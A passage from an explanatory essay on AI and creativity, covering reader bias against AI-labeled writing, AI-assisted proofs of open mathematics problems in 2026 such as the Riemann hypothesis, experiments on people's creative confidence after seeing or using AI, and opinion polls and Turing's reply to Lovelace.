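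This defense works only if her expectations are accurate. They may have been in 2023, when professionals' stories passed several times as many of Chakrabarty's tests as the models' stories did. But in the Villanova study, readers liked the ChatGPT stories more, so a reader who expected less from them was wrong. If the penalty comes from outdated expectations, it should shrink as people read more good AI writing. Readers with a higher opinion of AI already gave higher ratings to stories labeled as AI-written.

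The other defense is that people deserve credit for effort. Readers can reasonably care whether someone worked on a story and meant something by it, much as they care whether a painting is a forgery. Lawrence refuses to read AI fiction for pleasure because he sees no reason to read something that nobody made the effort to write. In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people rated a poem, a painting and a suit of armor more highly if they thought it had taken longer to make. This effect was stronger when quality was hard to judge, as it often is in literature.

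Effort is a good reason to admire a writer, and perhaps to pay more for a book, but it doesn't change how well a passage captures a style. Haverals and Martin asked only about style, so the 13.7 points look like an error in judgment. The language models' bias can't come from sympathy with a writer's effort. They probably picked it up from human writing about AI or from how companies trained them.

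The evidence from pictures also fits poorly with the idea of fair credit. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the effort people thought had gone into a painting influenced how much the label affected their ratings of liking and beauty, but not their ratings of worth. If people were giving credit for work, perceived effort should have mattered for worth instead, because extra work may justify a higher price but doesn't make a painting more beautiful.

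The labels "human" and "AI" are also a poor guide to effort. A poet can write a good poem in ten minutes, and someone else can spend a month steering a model through a novel. Readers who want to reward effort would need to know how the author wrote the text.

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, studied advertisements and other persuasive texts written by human experts, by GPT-4 and by the two together. Readers who didn't know the source preferred the AI's texts. Learning that a human expert had written a text raised readers' opinion of it, but learning that AI was involved made no difference. This looks more like favoritism toward people than hostility to machines. Readers may judge fiction differently, since few of them think of an advertisement as someone's self-expression.

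Experiments that compare only a human label with an AI label can't show whether a gap of 3% is a bonus for people, a penalty for machines or some of each. Researchers also need a third group who read the text with no label, though these readers will still guess who wrote it.

Fair or not, the penalty gives writers who use AI a reason to keep quiet about it. At Villanova, the most profitable choice would have been to publish ChatGPT's story under a human name, and most readers would not have noticed. Weisberg points out that people also write to express themselves and to work out what they think. Those benefits don't depend on readers' ratings, although earning a living from writing does.

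## AI discoveries in mathematics and computer science

Mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing about whether a proof is correct, while readers can disagree indefinitely about whether a story is good. An open problem also has no known answer that a language model could have memorized. A model that solves one has therefore produced something new, which a high score on a test of unusual uses for a brick can't establish. Until 2025 there were few such results. In 2026 AI models solved hundreds of open problems, including the most famous one in mathematics.

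### The argument that models discover nothing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He said that language models had memorized much of what people have written, yet had not made any new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine would surely have noticed a cure. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compared models to excellent students, who answer other people's questions well but don't ask the questions that overturn a field.

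In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which combined a language model with a program that scored its attempts, improved on the best known answers to a problem about sets of points. Skeptics could still give most of the credit to the automated search. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert get unstuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 had given him a useful step only after he explained several times why its answers were wrong.

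The argument combines two claims. The first, that models have not discovered anything, was nearly true in 2025 but is now false. The second is that they can't discover anything because they only rearrange what people have already written, and whether this is true depends on what counts as rearranging.

### How people check the answers

Some answers are easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerned rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, certain rules of this kind can always be reversed by another such rule. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Fable 5 disproved it with a 216-character counterexample. A mathematician can check a formula that short with ordinary algebra software.

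Most proofs are much longer, so researchers increasingly write them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still need to confirm that the code states the theorem they had in mind. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof. Aaronson noted in November that the technology described in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had a good record, since nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though researchers had retracted several without one.

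People also have to check that the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published.

### What the models solved

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one inch apart when n dots are drawn on a sheet of paper. Erdős thought the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model disproved this geometric conjecture using results from algebraic number theory, a different field. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model's arrangement gives about n^(1+ε) pairs, with ε around 10^−38, which is only slightly above the conjectured limit. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised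 the exponent to about 1.014.

The pace then increased. OpenAI began training another internal model on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September 21 the model had solved more than 100 open problems as well as the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. On October 6 the company published more than 370 results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) lists about a dozen of them and thinks any one could have been the result of the year in its area.

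One of the October results concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For n measurements, the best known method had taken about n log n steps. The model found one that takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million measurements, n log n is about 20 million, and the new formula lowers that by less than a hundred-thousandth of one step. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the method, but it is the first improvement on n log n in about 60 years.

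In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used a publicly available model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to solve a problem about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to link a group of towns. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best method without randomness was slower by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor was a major open problem for decades, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on it.

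Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes a statement by Khanna and his co-authors that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers normally want credit for their ideas, so a statement giving it away is fairly believable. Other papers describe a more even partnership. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that the ideas for two theorems were developed through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, which could mean almost any division of labor.

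### Corners and edges

On November 24 OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of limits. For example, a workshop might want to know how many tables and chairs to make with the wood and labor it has. The possible plans form a flat-sided shape with one dimension for each quantity, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard way to find such a plan, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

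In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest route between any two corners of a shape never has more edges than the shape's number of sides minus its number of dimensions. For a cube the limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is correct. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample, but the shortest route between two of its corners was only about 5% over the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial, a formula such as n² × d³, limits the route for every shape with n sides and d dimensions. Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration on this question in 2010, but it wasn't settled.

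The OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) was especially happy about the result and noted that OpenAI had also solved the problem from a second collaboration he had run. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts recalls that experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true and that most wouldn't have bet either way. She believed the result without reading the proof because it had a Lean certificate. The result has little practical use, partly because the smallest shape the proof constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

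The second result is a method for solving linear programs with a better upper bound on the number of arithmetic steps. Efficient methods have existed since Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, but their bounds grew with the number of digits in the data. The new method's bound depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

People posed both problems long ago, but it is unclear how much people helped to solve them. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the work.

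### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, roughly as if each number x had a 1 in ln x chance of being prime. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 implies that the true count of primes up to n never differs from this estimate by much more than the square root of n. Up to a million, the estimate is about 130 higher than the count of 78,498, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Mathematicians have checked an enormous number of cases without finding a proof that covers them all.

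On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to his account, as summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he began with an easier version of the question, then steered the work toward a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organizations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the day after he announced it.

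Nobody has read all of it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the mathematician Terence Tao said in October that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

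### Who chose the problems

In nearly all these cases people chose the problem, often many decades ago. By Wolf's standard, the models are still excellent students.

But a standard that requires posing the problem oneself would also exclude most great mathematicians. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, and his proof is still widely considered creative. Finding a good question and finding an answer are both creative, and the 2026 results are mainly evidence that AI can find answers.

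Claude's work in August 2026 is a partial exception. Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't find a proof, but it proved a result about a related problem, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Claude still moved from a question it couldn't answer to one it could, as mathematicians often do, although the two questions were close.

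In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want from their field instead of asking what will happen to it. Aaronson calls this choice of which mathematics is interesting a "final stronghold" for people. People may keep making that choice if they care about choosing for themselves. Separately, we can't tell whether models would choose badly by looking at results on problems that people had already picked.

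The companies also choose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that each had cost less than $2,000 but that the company hadn't said how many attempts had failed. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the problems attempted and said the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Failure rates matter to a mathematician deciding whether to rely on a model, but much less to the argument that models never discover anything, which a single discovery refutes.

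### New ideas or new combinations

Mathematicians have described the ideas in very different ways. One of the October results was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it connected old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Zador, the full proof needed no new kind of mathematics either, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

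Moshkovitz had a different impression of the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. She had worked toward a proof for many years, so she was well placed to recognize a borrowed idea. She told Aaronson that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" that resembled none of the codes she knew, and she called it "alien craziness". She sent these text messages on the evening of the release, so she may since have found something more familiar in the proof.

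Recombination is a weak objection anyway. Sawin and Dunn also build on other people's mathematics, and connecting two previously unconnected fields is one of the things mathematicians most admire. Tao had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection of this kind. It matters more how hard the combination was to find, and specialists had failed to find these combinations for decades.

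Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. The 17 million lines fit that comparison, but three hours of thinking for an average October result fits it less well. However, the two projects may have worked quite differently.

Mathematicians also value a proof for explaining why a theorem is true, and machines have done less of this. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it, so that a result eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Aaronson expects the digesting to take years for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts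 took about two weeks to start making sense of the weaker October result.

### Why a proof is easier to search for than a story

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test". With a reliable test, a model can fail thousands of times with little harm. If one attempt in 1,000 at a proof succeeds, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, which the proof checker Lean will identify. Companies can also use the checker's results to train the next model.

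Suppose that one story in 1,000 is brilliant, and that a judge classifies stories correctly 99% of the time. From 5,000 stories, the judge will choose the five brilliant ones and about 50 ordinary ones, so only one in eleven chosen stories will be brilliant. No real judge of fiction is nearly that accurate. Lyu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between people and language models even about practical ideas, such as ways to save water.

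A proof also only has to work once. It doesn't matter if a model gives everyone the same proof, but readers would mind all getting the same story. This helps explain how models can solve problems that no specialist could, while several of the best-known models score below the average person at listing ten unrelated nouns.

Models may improve at fiction in other ways, such as training on the work of admired authors, which won over expert readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But a model's skill at proofs doesn't guarantee good writing, even about mathematics. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that she needed AI help to read it, although its proof has a Lean certificate, which covers only the logic.

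## Experiments on confidence after seeing machine work

In experiments with ordinary work, such as jokes and short stories, comparison with AI has made people more confident in their own creativity. They tend to think of AI as a weak rival, even though it can now solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, and they are more confident of beating it than of beating another person. But people who have seen AI beat them, or who have used it in their own work, often report feeling less creative.

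### The same work under two names

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (2025), Reich and Teeny ran seven main experiments and four supplementary ones with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain. In the main experiments, each participant saw one short piece of work, such as a joke or a drawing. The researchers told some people that generative AI had made it and the others that another survey participant had. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have done better.

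Both groups saw the same work. AI wrote the joke, but the poem was a little-known one by Robert Frost. Readers of the poem thought they were comparing themselves with either a chatbot or a paid survey taker.

| What participants saw | People | Confidence, AI label | Confidence, human label | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
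| Poem by Robert Frost | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| A good or a bad caption | 802 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Story, second experiment | about 400 | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
| Factual paragraph | about 400 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.01 |

Except for the factual paragraph, these gaps are small to medium. If confidence follows a bell curve, a random person who saw the story under the AI label would be more confident than a random person who saw it under the human label about 68% of the time. The figure is 57% for the good and bad captions, and it would be 50% if the label made no difference.

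None of the seven main experiments had a group that saw unlabeled work or no work at all. Reich and Teeny describe the result as a boost in confidence from seeing AI work, but their main comparisons would also fit a drop in confidence from seeing a stranger's work.

The question is also ambiguous, because someone who is sure they could write a better story may have a high opinion of their own writing or a low opinion of the story. The first caption experiment helps separate these possibilities. Participants saw a cartoon of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat, with a caption by AI or by another person. They then wrote their own caption and rated how funny it was. Those who had seen the "AI" caption rated their own 3.52 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.16 for the others. Three research assistants who didn't know which group each caption came from gave the two groups' captions averages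 of 1.92 and 1.98, a difference that chance can easily explain.

The label changed what people thought of their captions without making the captions funnier. The comparison between the two groups shows this overestimation even if the research assistants were harder to amuse. But the effect on self-ratings was small, and the true gap could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.67 points. The three judges agreed only moderately, so the experiment could also have missed a slight improvement in the captions.

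### A weaker rival

Reich and Teeny explain their results with social comparison theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954. According to the theory, people judge their abilities by comparing themselves with others, especially when they have no objective measure, as with jokes. If people think AI is bad at humor, seeing a joke by AI leads them to compare themselves with a weaker rival.

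People probably have many chances to compare their own creativity with that of machines. Reich and Teeny asked 150 social media users how much of the content they saw there came from AI, and on average they guessed 29% of the humor and 42% of the visual art.

In every experiment with creative work, participants rated the supposed AI author as less able than the supposed human one. For example, they gave the "human" artist of the pencil drawing 5.78 out of 7 for drawing ability and the "AI" artist 4.63. Reich and Teeny then used statistical mediation to estimate how much of the label's effect on confidence came through people's opinion of the author. They estimated 0.44 of the 1.07-point gap in confidence for the drawing, but only 0.09 of the 0.72-point gap for the first caption experiment. Either something else produces much of the gap, or a single question is a poor measure of what people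 think of an author.

Reich and Teeny acknowledge that mediation analysis can't establish cause and effect. A participant may first decide that she could draw a hand better than the artist did, then rate the artist lower to match that judgment. Reich and Teeny therefore ran experiments that changed the conditions under which people compared themselves with AI.

In one experiment, participants saw the mouse cartoon with either a weak caption ("Back up, cat") or one that people in an earlier test had found much funnier. The AI label raised confidence by about the same amount in both cases. People seem to apply a general opinion of how funny AI is, even when the joke in front of them is good.

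Another experiment changed the type of writing. Half the participants read a story about rain, and half read a factual paragraph about how rain forms. Participants thought AI and people were about equally good at factual writing, and the label made no difference to their confidence about it. This is the best evidence that the label affects confidence because people consider AI the weaker writer, since the effect disappeared in the one case where they didn't. But the two texts also differed in other ways. People were much less confident overall about improving on the factual paragraph, perhaps because a correct explanation of rain doesn't leave much to improve.

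In two supplementary experiments with 800 people each, researchers varied how they described the author. When they described the AI as having more emotional depth, or as more authentic, people became less confident in their own ability. The same descriptions had the same effect when people were told the author was human. The AI label still raised confidence overall, but a short description can evidently shift people's opinion of AI.

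Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. People who have since read good AI stories may no longer feel superior to an AI author. However, people in the poem experiment who knew more about AI, or had seen more of its work, were not significantly less confident than the others.

The experiments were also short, usually one to three minutes, and Reich and Teeny don't know how long the extra confidence lasts. The effect would matter much less if it faded by the next morning than if it led someone to take up writing.

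### Does confidence make people try?

In the first story experiment, Reich and Teeny offered participants the chance to write their own story afterward, using the same outline. Of those who thought AI had written the first story, 23.5% said yes, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had written it. Each group had about 200 people, so that is roughly 47 people against 29, and the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percentage points. Participants who said yes did not have to write anything.

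Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, got the opposite result with larger, nationally representative samples from the United States and the Netherlands. They asked 3,628 people to rate three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half read that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the other half read that a marketing professional had. At the end, everyone could add a slogan of their own.

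Participants rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive under the AI label, and they trusted AI less to write good ones. The label also lowered the share who wrote a slogan by 3.4 percentage points, a drop of roughly an eighth, given that about 26% of all participants wrote one. If Reich and Teeny are right, these lower opinions of AI's work should have encouraged people to try.

Most of the drop came from the Netherlands, where it was about 4.5 points. In the United States it was less than one point, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance. The American estimate is uncertain by about six points in either direction, so it is compatible with a small increase in willingness but not with one of nine points.

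One possible explanation is that the AI label made people more confident in their ability but less interested in using it, since there may seem little point in adding to a job that a machine has already done. Nikolova and colleagues didn't ask people how well they thought they could write a slogan. Participants also found the task slightly less meaningful under the AI label, by about 0.07 standard deviations.

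The two experiments also measured different things. Reich and Teeny counted people who said they wanted to write, while Nikolova and colleagues counted people who wrote. The human rivals differed too, but that makes the disagreement harder to explain, because a marketing professional should be more intimidating than a fellow survey participant. People who saw the professional's name should have been especially reluctant to compete.

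Nikolova and colleagues also discuss Abel and Johnson's experiment with a story credited either to AI or to a human author. People who saw the AI label typed about 19% more words in a later transcription task. But only people who had chosen to continue did the task, and copying text shows persistence rather than a wish to create.

### When the machine's work is better

A good AI caption can make people less confident than a bad human one does. In the experiment with good and bad captions, seeing a good caption instead of a bad one lowered people's confidence by 1.40 points, while the AI label raised it by only 0.42 points. People may feel sure they could beat AI in general and still lose confidence when they see it do something well.

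Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the writers who had competed with AI at imitating famous authors. Expert judges had preferred the human passages until the researchers fine-tuned the model on each author's books. Before the interviews, each writer received ten pairs of passages in which a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred an AI passage to another person's.

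Several writers said the discovery had shaken them. One reported "doubts about my own grasp over language" and wondered whether their writing would ever reach the level of the AI passages. Another returned to their own work to look for something a machine couldn't imitate. Others mainly lost confidence as readers. One, who edits school essays and had felt good at spotting AI, found the fine-tuned passages "surprising and frightening".

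These interviews show how some writers reacted, but they are a poor guide to how much confidence writers lose in general. The AI had won in all 15 pairs. Expert judges had preferred the human writing in 83% of comparisons with models that worked only from a prompt, so a writer could have won most of those contests and still received a list of ten losses. The interviewers also asked directly whether the discovery had affected the writers' confidence, which invites people to say that it had.

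Losing to another person can also lower a writer's confidence. To find out whether losing to a machine lowers it more, researchers could tell some writers that AI wrote the winning passages and others that a fellow student did, and measure everyone's confidence before and after.

### Rating one's own work after using AI

AI can also affect people's view of their creativity when they use it as a tool. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026), 201 Americans and then 250 Britons, all regular users of AI, recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans gave their own work an average of 5.40 for creativity and the AI-assisted work 4.48. The British results were almost the same, and the British participants also rated other qualities:

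| British participants' ratings | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Uniqueness | 5.42 | 4.21 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |

The gap in quality is about half the gap in creativity. People seem to think AI helps them make something nearly as good as their own work but clearly less creative. Perhaps they give AI some of the credit, and take "how creative is it?" to mean how much creativity they put in.

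Participants chose which two works to recall, though, so someone might compare a song she is proud of with a birthday invitation she made with a chatbot in five minutes. The types of work were similar overall, with writing and visual art the most common in both cases. But no judges saw the works, so the participants may have been right that the AI-assisted ones were less creative.

People's beliefs about their ability show a similar gap. *Am I Still Creative?* (Faiella, Zielińska and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 survey of 273 people who had used AI tools. Participants rated statements about how creative they were, as well as versions of the same statements about working with AI. They felt 0.75 standard deviations less creative with AI than in general. People with a low opinion of their creativity were unlikely to feel creative with AI, and many with a high opinion didn't either.

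A few experiments have tested whether using AI lowers a person's confidence, which a survey like this can't show. Faiella and colleagues describe one by Tang and colleagues in which working with another person on creative tasks strengthened people's belief in their own creativity, but working with ChatGPT did not.

*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) reports a decline in general belief in their own creativity among design students in the AI group. The change in their belief minus the change in the comparison group's was −0.54, which was statistically significant. The students' confidence about the specific task didn't improve significantly. One possible reason is that students who choose among a machine's designs can't easily tell which ideas were theirs.

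Beginners may react differently. In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a small study of novice music makers, many of the students said AI had made them more confident. One "never would have made a song" without it. The study relied on self-reports, but the difference from the design students makes sense, because design students have already practiced the skill that AI takes over. A person who has never written a song has little confidence to lose, and AI fills in the skills they lack.

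Reich and Teeny similarly suggest applying their finding by showing nervous students an essay by AI instead of one by a classmate. This might help them get started, but in the caption experiment the extra confidence didn't lead to better work.

People may also compare their AI-assisted work with other people's. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima and Redmiles (2024) held an AI art competition with 432 people, in which some made images and others judged them. Participants rated their own images more favorably on quality, creativity and effort, especially when the ratings decided who won money. Some of this may be tactical, since contestants can give their own images top marks without believing the images deserve them. But the result is compatible with the one from Carson and colleagues, because people can consider their AI images less creative than the pictures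 they draw by hand but more creative than everyone else's AI images.

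## What people now count as distinctively human

People who lose to a machine can lower their opinion of themselves or decide that the contest was never about anything important. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin thought they saw the second reaction when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* that people discussing these victories kept returning to what AI still couldn't do. People could react the same way about creativity, now that machines do some creative work well.

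### Reading about AI

Santoro and Monin tested the idea in *The AI Effect* (2023). They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were attributes they thought people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, feeling love and having a sense of humor. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The participants rated humans slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones, and humans came out ahead on all 20.

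Around 800 other people then read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. Afterward, they rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Further experiments, which brought the total to about 5,100 people, found the same effect. In one of them, just mentioning that AI was advancing produced it.

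Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but people didn't. Those who read about AI considered logic as central to human nature as did those who hadn't. Reading about AI only led people to give more weight to the attributes that machines lacked.

Creativity was not among the 20 attributes, so the experiments can't show directly whether people now see it as more essential to being human. News about AI should make it seem more essential if people think AI lacks creativity, and should leave its importance about the same if they think AI has it. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

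Other research found the opposite reaction. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when software agents show social and emotional skills, people credit them with something like a human mind and then judge real people as less human. When the agents have abilities that no person has, people contrast them with humans instead. A sympathetic chatbot may therefore make people and machines seem more alike, while a proof 17 million lines long may make them seem less alike.

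Some people hold what Millet and colleagues called "anthropocentric creativity beliefs" in 2023. Carson and colleagues quote their definition as "the conviction that creativity is a uniquely human characteristic" and the essence of being human. The more strongly people hold these beliefs, the more they lower their rating of a work when they learn or suspect that AI made it.

### What the polls find

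Hardly any pollsters have repeated a question about AI and creativity, so it is hard to say whether opinion has changed. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults how AI compares with humans at answering different kinds of questions. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, the figures were 33% and 28%. Creativity was the only one of the three where more people rated AI worse (37%) than better (25%). Frequent AI users rated it higher on all three.

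An earlier poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compared AI with people who do a job professionally. The table shows how 1,122 Americans thought AI would compare a decade later:

| Work | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | 34% | 22% | 27% | 17% |
| Visual art | 28% | 24% | 35% | 13% |
| Music | 20% | 22% | 43% | 15% |
| Novels | 20% | 22% | 45% | 13% |
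| TV scripts | 19% | 26% | 43% | 13% |
| Stand-up comedy | 13% | 20% | 54% | 14% |

Someone who expects AI to be less funny than a professional comedian may still expect it to be funnier than their own colleagues. The poll also asked how AI compares with professionals in visual art today, and 20% thought it was already better while 42% thought it was worse.

Another poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, repeated the question about the next decade and found that 26% expected AI to be better at visual art and 32% expected it to be worse. Both figures are within about three points of those in the table, so they show no clear change. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), from April, 29% of respondents had used AI to generate creative ideas and 37% wouldn't consider it, compared with 26% and 33% in the earlier YouGov's *AI Uses*. These small differences could easily be chance. The share who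 had used AI to look up an answer rose more, from 51% to 60%.

People answer much more harshly when asked whether AI can be creative at all. In 2025, Loakman and Lin (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI to answer on a scale from 1, a strong no, to 5. The strongest no came from 74% of the public and 32% of the practitioners. The averages were 1.50 and 2.53, so even the practitioners leaned toward no. If one randomly chosen person from each group compared answers, the practitioner's would be higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

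These people don't represent the general population. Loakman and Lin recruited them through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people fill in each other's surveys, and most lived in Europe. The public respondents also had a low opinion of AI in general, rating its present effect on society 1.60 on average, so some of the "no" answers may express dislike of AI.

The wording probably matters too. YouGov asked who gives better answers, while Loakman and Lin asked what AI can be. Someone can think a chatbot writes better slogans than most people and still not consider it creative. The public's average for whether AI can be creative was close to its average for whether AI can think and be conscious (1.44), which suggests many people see these as nearly the same question.

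Other polls measure what people expect AI to do to human creativity. In a June 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 53% of American adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and 16% said it would improve it. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) found that a majority also held a negative view that December. People may judge AI's effect on their own creativity differently. Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026) reports that young adults were evenly split over whether chatbots helped or hurt their creativity.

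Americans are also divided about whether it matters that AI made a work of art. In another survey, Pew Research Center asked people to imagine learning that AI had made a painting they liked. 49% said they would like it less, and 48% said their opinion wouldn't change. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%.

### Lovelace's objection

Polls show what people believe about machines, not whether they are right. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to decide whether machines can think by something like a Gallup poll. He proposed a test by conversation instead, then answered a list of objections, including one from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she had published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" (quoted in The Marginalian's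 *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition*, 2026) and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied that Lovelace was describing the machine she knew, and that her having no reason to expect more from it didn't mean no machine could do more. As for the objection that machines never do anything really new, he doubted that people do either, since a person's original work may have grown out of what a teacher taught them or from following well-known principles.

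Perhaps the objection means that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people who found this impossible were mistakenly assuming, as philosophers are prone to, that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately sees everything that follows from them. Critics might say the surprise comes from a creative act in the person surprised, but Turing answered that this would be just as true if the surprise came from another person or a book.

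The point about surprise is a weaker reply to Lovelace than the point about teaching. A pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at long division, but people don't call it original. To answer the point about teaching, Lovelace's defenders have to say what people do beyond working on what they have learned.

Taken literally, her sentence no longer describes today's machines. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to disprove Erdős's conjecture about pairs of dots, so they could only ask a model for the result, not order it to carry out the steps.

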